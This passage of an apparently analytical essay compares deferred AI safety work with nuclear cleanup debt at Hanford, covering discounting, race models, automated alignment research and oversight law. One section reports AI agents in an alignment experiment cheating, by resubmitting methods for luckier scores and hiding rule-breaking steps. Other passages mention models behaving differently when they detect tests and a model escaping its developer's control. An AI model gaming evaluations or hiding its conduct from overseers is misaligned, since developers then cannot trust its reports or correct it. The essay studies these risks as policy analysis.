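| Models that act, spread and notice tests | Large difference | More worrying |
| Retraining and withdrawal | Large difference for models the developer controls | Less worrying |
| Private owners and investors | Moderate difference | More worrying on balance |
| Safety work that improves the product | Moderate difference | Less worrying for faults customers notice |
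| Sudden harm | Possibly a large difference | More worrying |

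## When is it rational to put safety work off?

Putting safety work off is rational when the money saved by waiting is worth more than the harm risked in the meantime. A single owner with no competitors can settle the question with a short calculation. That calculation is less useful when other people bear the harm, and it fails when nobody could recover from the loss. Competition can also make it rational for each rival to hurry, even though all of them end up worse off.

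### The cost of waiting

Suppose an owner can close a safety gap now or T years from now. The present cost of waiting, meaning the sum that would cover everything if the owner invested it today, is

P·exp((g − r)T) + hL(1 − exp(−rT))/r

The first part is the cost of the later repair and the second is the expected harm until then. The expression exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and it describes steady compound growth. The other terms are:

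- P, the principal, or what the repair would cost today
- g, the yearly growth in that cost after inflation, which is negative if the repair gets cheaper
- r, the discount rate, at which future costs count for less each year because money invested today earns a return
- T, the number of years the owner waits
- h, the chance each year of a harmful event while the gap is open
- L, the size of the harm in money

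Suppose an owner puts off a $1 billion repair for 50 years and the discount rate is 3 percent. If the repair cost stays level, the owner needs to invest only $0.22 billion now to cover it. If the cost grows by 5 percent a year, it will reach about $12 billion, and the owner needs to invest $2.7 billion now. If nothing could go wrong in the meantime, waiting would save money whenever the repair cost grew more slowly than the investment.

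If there is also a 0.5 percent chance each year of a $20 billion loss, the expected harm is $100 million a year, or about $2.6 billion in present value over the 50 years.

| Yearly change in repair cost | Later repair ($ billion) | Expected harm ($ billion) | Cost of waiting ($ billion) | Cost of repairing now ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% | 0.02 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Level | 0.22 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1 |
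| Grows 5% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 1 |

Counting the harm expected during the delay changes the better choice from waiting to repairing now, even if the repair later becomes almost free. If the repair cost stays the same, waiting is worthwhile only when a year's expected harm is less than a year's return on the repair money. Here the expected harm is $100 million and the return is $30 million, so the owner should repair now.

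If the repair is getting cheaper and the danger is small, the best plan may be to wait and then act. Suppose the cost falls by 5 percent a year and the yearly chance of the loss is 0.1 percent. At first, each year of waiting saves about $80 million and adds $20 million of expected harm. After 28 years the repair costs $250 million, and another year of waiting would save no more than the expected harm it adds, so the owner should stop waiting.

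The formula is simplest when the danger stays the same, but a corroding tank becomes more likely to leak, and the town beside it may grow. The formula also assumes that the repair will work and that somebody will actually invest the money. Otherwise, later taxpayers pay the full price. Discounting at 3 percent also counts a death 50 years from now as less than a quarter of a death today, and discounting lives is much harder to defend than discounting money.

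### Losses that fall on others, or on everyone

An owner who bears only a tenth of the loss faces $0.26 billion of expected harm instead of $2.6 billion. If the repair cost stays level, waiting has an expected cost of $0.48 billion to that owner, about half the cost of acting now, but still $2.8 billion to everyone together. In this example, any owner who bears less than 30 percent of the loss will prefer to wait.

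A manager who expects to leave in five years has even less reason to act, because a successor will pay for the repair. If the manager's budget bears a tenth of the loss, five years of exposure costs that budget about $46 million, while the repair costs $1 billion.

The formula fails in a different way when nobody can recover from the loss. It relies on an average, which suits a government that faces thousands of separate risks and can pay for the few that go wrong. Over 50 years, a yearly chance of 0.5 percent adds up to a 22 percent chance of at least one disaster. If that disaster would destroy the company, or humanity, there would be no later years in which to make up for it and perhaps nobody left to make the repair.

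No value for the loss L is defensible in such a case, yet the answer depends almost entirely on that value. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites work by Weitzman and others showing that the usual calculations fail under deep uncertainty about catastrophes, and that this justifies aggressive precaution. It is more sensible to decide what chance of such a loss is acceptable before comparing costs.

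### Did waiting pay off in nuclear cleanup?

Waiting worked well in nuclear cleanup when radioactive decay reduced the hazard. Leaving Hanford's fuel in its pools for a few more months let nearly all the iodine-131 decay and had few drawbacks, since the fuel was fairly well contained in the meantime. Where no safe cleanup method existed, waiting was sometimes the only choice.

Waiting for better technology has worked poorly at Hanford. The expected cost of the site's waste treatment plant has quadrupled after inflation since 2000. That is growth of about 5.6 percent a year, well above a 3 percent discount rate, though part of it reflects a bad first estimate, so the true rate is lower. The largest saving now available there would come from grout, an old technology. At Rocky Flats, the savings came from finishing the cleanup sooner.

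The best argument for Hanford's delay is that the money was useful elsewhere. The site saved $375 million to $590 million in 2025 dollars by discharging tank waste into the soil. Invested at 3 percent above inflation since 1950, those savings would have grown to between $3.6 billion and $5.6 billion, enough to run the Hanford cleanup for one to two years. Nobody knows how much the discharges added to the cleanup bill, but if they added more than about 1.5 percent of the lowest current estimate for the site, they lost money, before counting harm to people.

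### Racing a rival

A lone owner can decide whether to wait or act based on the costs, but a competitor that stops to do safety work may lose the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this problem for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

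A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and the enmity are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose full safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises that chance to about 51 percent, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also creates a 1 percent chance of disaster if the team wins, which lowers that payoff by only 0.005. Both teams therefore make the cut.

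The cuts stop when both safety levels reach 0.5. The winner's AI then has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, so winning is worth half as much. With a further cut, a team would gain 0.005 from better odds of winning and lose 0.005 from the added risk of disaster. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

If n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Here e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If μ and e are both 1, five teams would face an 80 percent chance of disaster. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams would face none. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because cutting corners then does less to help a team win.

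Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. AI companies publish their models' test scores, so the last column probably describes them best. But the race model covers only information about capability. Publishing the results of safety tests might instead make teams less likely to gamble, if it reassured them that their rivals weren't neglecting safety.

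The model is small and leaves a lot out. It assumes that safety work only slows a team down, although in practice some of it improves the product. It also assumes that the race has a single winner, which matters because a small lead is more dangerous when it is decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this is usually the case.

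In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the prospect of a worse disaster makes competitors more cautious because losing to a rival looks better by comparison, which amounts to lower enmity. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion for a catastrophe that would ruin both competitors whoever caused it. The harm appears in both their payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first, so making the catastrophe worse deters neither of them.

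The two models differ on whether one competitor's caution makes everyone safer. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead regardless. That seems too pessimistic when a careful leader can slow the whole field, or when the competitors can still agree on limits. Tan cites an earlier model in which two players deciding whether to race hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

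### When safety research adds to the danger

Better safety research can increase the total risk by encouraging competitors to use more dangerous technology. In a hypothetical example, a country has a modest weapon with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a more powerful one with a 25 percent chance. It uses only the modest one. Researchers then reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 10 percent. The country decides that this is safe enough and switches to it, which raises the chance of a disaster from 2 to 10 percent. If the researchers had reduced the risk to 1 percent, the switch would have made everyone safer.

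Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found this effect in a model of two states that can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. The effect arises when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies. If competitors are already using those technologies, safety research can't weaken their restraint, so it is more clearly worthwhile.

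Their model also shows when a competitor that has fallen behind becomes dangerous. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners because it sees no better way to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

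### The case for waiting in AI

The strongest case for postponing alignment work is that later AI systems may do it better, and that some problems cannot be studied until capable models exist. If so, the repair cost in the formula falls quickly. Pachocki supports this argument with two advances in alignment that were closely tied to general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was key to making the early AI assistants. Monitoring a model's chain of thought became possible only after developers had built models that reason in writing.

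Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, with people still involved, rather than leave alignment until the end. For each more capable model, developers would build a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and they would slow down when their confidence in safety fell behind. OpenAI has passed up extra work on mathematical ability because it considers automated research, including alignment research, more urgent.

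Automated alignment research already works on some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their scores. On every fault, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked in models up to 4.7 times larger.

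The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers used for training, while the people were paid $150. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

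These results weaken the case for waiting, at least for faults that existing tests can measure, because today's models can already help fix them. They provide little evidence about harder problems, such as supervising a system with more knowledge than its supervisors. AI agents also still need human help with much of their other work. According to OpenAI, more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help at least once, and its researchers rarely handed high-level planning to the agents (Fortune, 2026).

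### Can developers trust the helpers?

An AI system that helps with alignment may not be aligned itself. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents cheated in 2.4 percent of their runs. Some resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers detected and excluded these runs, but cheating is easier to catch when the rules are clear and the test is fixed.

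AIs that help with safety research could mislead their developers even if they are honest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. Much of this work has no clear test of success, and people's judgement of it is unreliable. For example, somebody has to decide what an AI's good behaviour in a harmless experiment implies about its behaviour where real harm is possible. Training an AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

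In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. The risk also accumulates when each generation of AI systems approves the next. If each of ten generations had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly approving its successor, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40 percent.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a more hopeful plan of starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems could do much of that work, and the results could help people automate the rest safely. This seems the strongest argument for automation, but it depends on the checkable work being useful for the problems that are hard to check. If it isn't, the finding of Stafford and colleagues becomes a concern, because fixing the measurable faults could make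 a company confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

The same automated researchers can also speed up the work that creates the danger. Bowkis and colleagues point out that progress in capability is generally easier to measure than progress in alignment, which makes capability easier to improve by trial and error. Unless a company deliberately directs its automated researchers towards alignment, they may widen the gap between capability and alignment instead of closing it.

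### Exposure and the leader's head start

Hanford's waste became less radioactive while cleanup was delayed, but AI gets better at helping with alignment work only if somebody builds a more capable system. The progress that makes alignment work cheaper therefore also raises the chance and the size of a disaster. Suppose that waiting three years would cut the cost of some alignment work from $10 billion to $1 billion. At a 3 percent discount rate, an added chance of about 0.3 percent a year of losing $1 trillion would cancel the saving. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade comes to at least 1 percent a year, for a far larger loss. Only part of that danger would come from putting alignment work off, but a small part would be enough to cancel the saving.

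A company could reduce this exposure by stopping at a certain capability level and using the models it already had for alignment research. It would need a large enough lead to avoid being overtaken, and Toby Ord's argument based on Soviet espionage suggests that it wouldn't have one. He estimated that, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas in AI would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years, so a leader that started a similar programme only after pulling ahead could lose its lead before the work was half done.

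Ord recognised that the Soviet Union may have been unusually good at spying, since it could recruit scientists who sympathised with communism. Even with stolen ideas, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and separation plants, so its first test came four years after the American one. The need for advanced chips and data centres could give a leading AI company some of the same protection. But a thief who copies an AI model gets the finished product, not just plans like those a spy could copy at Los Alamos.

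## What would keep such debts from building up?

The nuclear remedies that worked best took the money, or the power to enforce a rule, out of the builder's hands. Owners of civilian reactors, for example, set aside money for dismantling them in advance, in funds they cannot spend on other things. Remedies that relied on the goodwill of the Department of Energy (DOE) did less well, and since 2025 DOE has weakened several of them. AI developers face binding rules in Europe and California, and soon will in New York and Illinois, but the American laws mostly require them to disclose their safety plans without setting a minimum level of safety.

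### Outside oversight

An outside overseer can raise problems that a production manager has reasons to ignore. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988, a few weeks after DOE closed the P-reactor at Savannah River. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law, which describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants. Congress thus let DOE keep regulating its own nuclear safety and added the Board as an adviser. The Board monitors about 100 facilities at ten sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). It cannot fine DOE or give it orders, but it can make public recommendations that DOE must answer publicly.

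DOE sometimes rejects the Board's recommendations, including a 2019 one about the tritium plants at Savannah River, where an earthquake and fire could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. But the Board says DOE gave it full access to plants and records for most of three decades.

DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that its access problems had become the worst in its history. DOE explicitly denied eight of its requests in the first half of 2026, including some for reports and meetings that the Board's staff had been able to access for years. One request was for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The Board also had to give up a review of the electrical testers that protect weapons there from stray electricity, a danger that Sandia's engineers had worried about in the 1970s.

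DOE replied that some of the documents were internal or preliminary and that others went beyond the Board's remit. That may be partly right, since the law limits the Board to defence nuclear facilities. But the Board said the redactions also hid safety information about facilities within its remit. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the dispute was still going on in late November.

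The Board also has only one of its five seats filled, as Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported. It has lacked a quorum since January 2025, and it loses the power to issue formal recommendations after a year with fewer than three members, according to The Spokesman-Review. It has stopped posting many routine safety reports while it works with DOE on a review of sensitive documents, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The Board caused some of its earlier troubles itself. GAO describes years of quarrels among the members, although the Board had dealt with most of the resulting criticism by 2025.

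The law excludes the naval reactor programme from the Board's authority, yet the programme built up only a small cleanup debt. A good record is therefore possible without this kind of overseer, at least where crews live beside the reactor.

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its planned staff and budget inadequate. DOE and the White House weakened the American Board by leaving seats unfilled and letters unanswered, while its legal powers stayed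 the same, and the AI Office could be weakened in the same way.

### Enforceable deadlines

In May 1989 DOE, the EPA and Washington State signed the Tri-Party Agreement, which set dated milestones for cleaning up Hanford. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Fernald, that states could not fine a federal agency for past violations of the hazardous waste and water laws. Congress reversed this for hazardous waste in the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992. The Act also required DOE to write treatment plans for waste that was both hazardous and radioactive.

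DOE began making glass at Hanford 26 years after the original date, and small penalties may be part of the reason. The Tri-Party Agreement allows fines of up to $5,000 for the first week of a missed milestone and up to $10,000 for each week after that. A year's delay would therefore cost at most about $515,000, or 0.015 percent of what Congress gave Hanford for 2026. Congress decides whether DOE has enough money to meet the deadlines, but it does not pay the fine.

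The deadlines gave Washington State grounds to sue DOE, but they also encouraged DOE to start building the treatment plant before finishing the design. Deadlines are most useful for work that engineers already know how to do.

A law requiring companies to solve alignment by 2028 would achieve little, but companies can easily meet a deadline for reporting an accident. Under the new Illinois law, the largest developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, 200 times the highest Illinois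 fine.

### Money set aside in advance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the owner of a civilian reactor to show that it will have enough money to dismantle the plant. Most owners pay into a trust fund outside their control while the plant is earning revenue. These funds deal with two weaknesses of the weapons complex, where cleanup had to compete with production for each year's budget and the managers who made the waste had retired before the cleanup bill arrived.

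Collecting money in advance was not enough to get spent nuclear fuel disposed of. From 1983 to 2014, the owners of nuclear power stations paid the government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to take their fuel away, or about $8 million a year for a large reactor. The government was supposed to start taking the fuel in 1998 but still has no repository. The fees went into a fund that holds more than $40 billion, which the Department of Energy cannot spend without approval from Congress.

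Neither the state laws nor the European Act requires AI developers to set money aside for future safety work. OpenAI came closest when it promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but this resembled a nuclear dismantling fund without a trustee, because the company could still use the computers for something else. A proper fund would put the money or computing power under outside control, and could also pay someone to guard a failed company's models. It would help with alignment only as far as research can, since funding does not guarantee a solution, just as $40 billion has not produced a nuclear waste repository.

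### Liability and insurance

Having to pay for the harm they cause gives builders a reason to prevent it and gives their insurers a reason to check their precautions. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of civilian reactors must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The insurance and the pool now provide about $16 billion together, and the Act caps the industry's liability at that amount.

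The contractors that ran the weapons plants had much weaker incentives to operate safely. The government agreed to cover their liability for nuclear accidents, so Hanford's former operators had little of their own money at stake in the long lawsuits brought by people living downwind. Since 1988 DOE has been able to fine many of its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, which restores some of that incentive.

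AI liability law is unsettled. The Illinois law gives injured people no new right to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state laws on AI developers' liability. Developers would welcome a single national rule, but one that shields them from lawsuits would leave more of the risk with the public. Liability also stops working as a deterrent when the possible harm exceeds everything a company and its insurers own, so it can discourage a billion-dollar accident much better than a global catastrophe.

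### A record of known gaps

In 1990 Congress ordered DOE to list the Hanford tanks that might release waste because of rising heat or pressure. The "watch list" came to include tanks with flammable gas or with ferrocyanide left over from the effort to free tank space in the 1950s. In 1993 DOE installed a pump to stir the waste in the most troublesome gas tank, so that hydrogen would escape steadily instead of in bursts. Sampling showed that most of the ferrocyanide had broken down with age. By 2001 DOE had taken every tank off the list. The work succeeded partly because the list was short and each entry named a particular tank that Congress could ask about.

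Wallich and Douglas's proposed AI register would work similarly, with a card for each safety gap. A card records the developer's safety claim, the evidence for it, the likely trajectory of the gap, the exposure, the decision about what to do, and when to review that decision. Their example is a chatbot that becomes an agent able to use tools. Filled in with illustrative details, its card might change like this:

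| Field | Chatbot at release | After it gets email, files and a web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It refuses dangerous requests | It also takes only actions its user would approve |
| Evidence | Tests of typed conversations | The same tests, which involve no actions |
| Trajectory | Stable while it only writes text | Grows with every new tool and longer task |
| Exposure | A user may believe a bad answer | It may delete files or send private data to strangers |
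| Decision | Release | Require a person's approval for deletions and messages |
| Review | In six months | Before adding a tool, and after any incident |

The debt in this example appeared because the product changed without new evidence of its safety, even though nobody removed a safeguard. Suppose the chatbot makes a serious mistake in one reply out of 1,000, and the agent is equally reliable at each step. On a 200-step task, the agent would have about an 18 percent chance of making at least one such mistake, if the mistakes are independent. A manager looking only at the old test result would not see this increase in risk.

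Companies have reasons to dislike such a register. A list of known weaknesses could help attackers, though a developer could show the full version to auditors and publish only a summary. The list could also help people suing the company. AEC officials hid medical research in the 1940s because they feared lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that good documentation lowers the legal risk for responsible developers. That is plausible if a company acts on its cards, but much less so if it lets them pile up.

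A more serious difficulty is that nobody can write a card for a gap they have not noticed, and a tidy register may make managers overconfident. Cards for some known gaps are also hard to fill in honestly. For a model that might behave differently when its inputs look like a test, the "exposure" field would be close to a guess. Even so, a card with that entry clearly labeled as a guess would give the next manager more information than Hanford's engineers had when they searched for unrecorded waste.

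### What binds AI developers now

| Law | Takes effect | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No required audits |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No required audits |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office can demand access to models |

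The three state laws share a template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One listed cause is a model escaping its developer's control. However, each company still writes its own framework and could rewrite a requirement that it found difficult to meet.

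The state laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order was meant to limit state regulation of AI, and KPMG considers it unclear whether the federal government will challenge these three. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal proposal so far but thinks it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

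Current federal policy is mostly voluntary. A June 2026 order calls for a framework in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis that October called the result a licensing system in practice. The government has therefore stopped a release, a power the DNFSB never had over reactors, but it has published no standard for when it would do so again.

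International commitments are weaker. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, The Next Web reported, but it has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Pachocki proposes turning policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into widely mandated safety bars that a developer must meet to continue development. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. His essay does not specify where the bars should be, and regulators would struggle to set them while models can detect when they are being tested. But a standard can be useful before anyone knows how to meet it. The Pentagon's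 1968 limits on warhead accidents led Sandia to discover that it could not show whether the existing weapons were safe.

### Would restraint help a rival?

The usual objection to binding limits is that a country that slows down will lose to one that does not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. If he is right about the stakes, even a small delay could do serious harm. American law also cannot bind Chinese laboratories in China.

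Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, and he calls racing ahead at all costs absurd. Coordination does not help much if China refuses, but several of the remedies would take little time. Reporting an incident or keeping a register does not stop a training run, and a shared rule would stop American companies from cutting safety to beat one another. European rules also apply to foreign developers that sell in Europe, including Chinese ones. China's possible refusal is a much stronger objection to a long unilateral pause. Even then, a country can lose its lead by neglecting safety, as the United States found in 1988, when it could no longer make tritium for its weapons.

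### DOE's new reactor and radiation rules

DOE has loosened some of its own safety rules since 2025. In May of that year, President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three experimental reactors and aim to have them running by 4 July 2026. DOE already regulated its own reactors, and it extended this power to private designs in the programme. Officials then rewrote the internal orders that govern the reactors. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) found that they had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. DOE shared the new orders with the companies months before the public saw them.

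Several of the cuts concern things that went wrong at Hanford. The new orders require less record-keeping and drop detailed rules on packaging and monitoring radioactive waste. Operators no longer have to use the "best available technology" to protect water supplies. DOE used to prohibit most radioactive discharges into public sewers, but now says only that operators should avoid them.

DOE also decided to abandon ALARA, the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limit. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the change would reduce the burden on nuclear energy and fit the scientific evidence. A DOE lawyer had earlier told reactor companies that the department's job was to make sure government was "no longer a barrier". DOE says safety remains its top priority. Some independent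 experts, including Kathryn Huff, a former head of DOE's nuclear energy office, agree that operators have applied ALARA too strictly. But Huff criticised the other changes and the secrecy.

The evidence on radiation gives some support to both sides. In the international study of nuclear workers, the average dose added only about 1 percent to the death rate from solid cancer. But doses were low partly because employers kept them well below the limit. A worker who received the full American limit of 50 millisieverts every year for ten years would have about 25 times the average dose. Based on the study's findings, that would raise the death rate from solid cancer by 26 percent.

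Fortune (2026) reported in July that DOE had stopped using ALARA. The NRC, the civilian regulator, proposed dropping it the same month, saying the dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that the proposal would also raise the dose limits for radioactive discharges. Part of the pressure comes from AI, since Amazon, Google and Meta are backing new reactors to power their data centres.

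DOE could change its orders quickly because they are internal documents that need no public comment. Changing its formal regulations requires public notice, and in July its main regulation on workers' radiation exposure was still under revision. An AI company's safety framework is even easier to change than a DOE order, as Anthropic's frequent revisions of its policy show.
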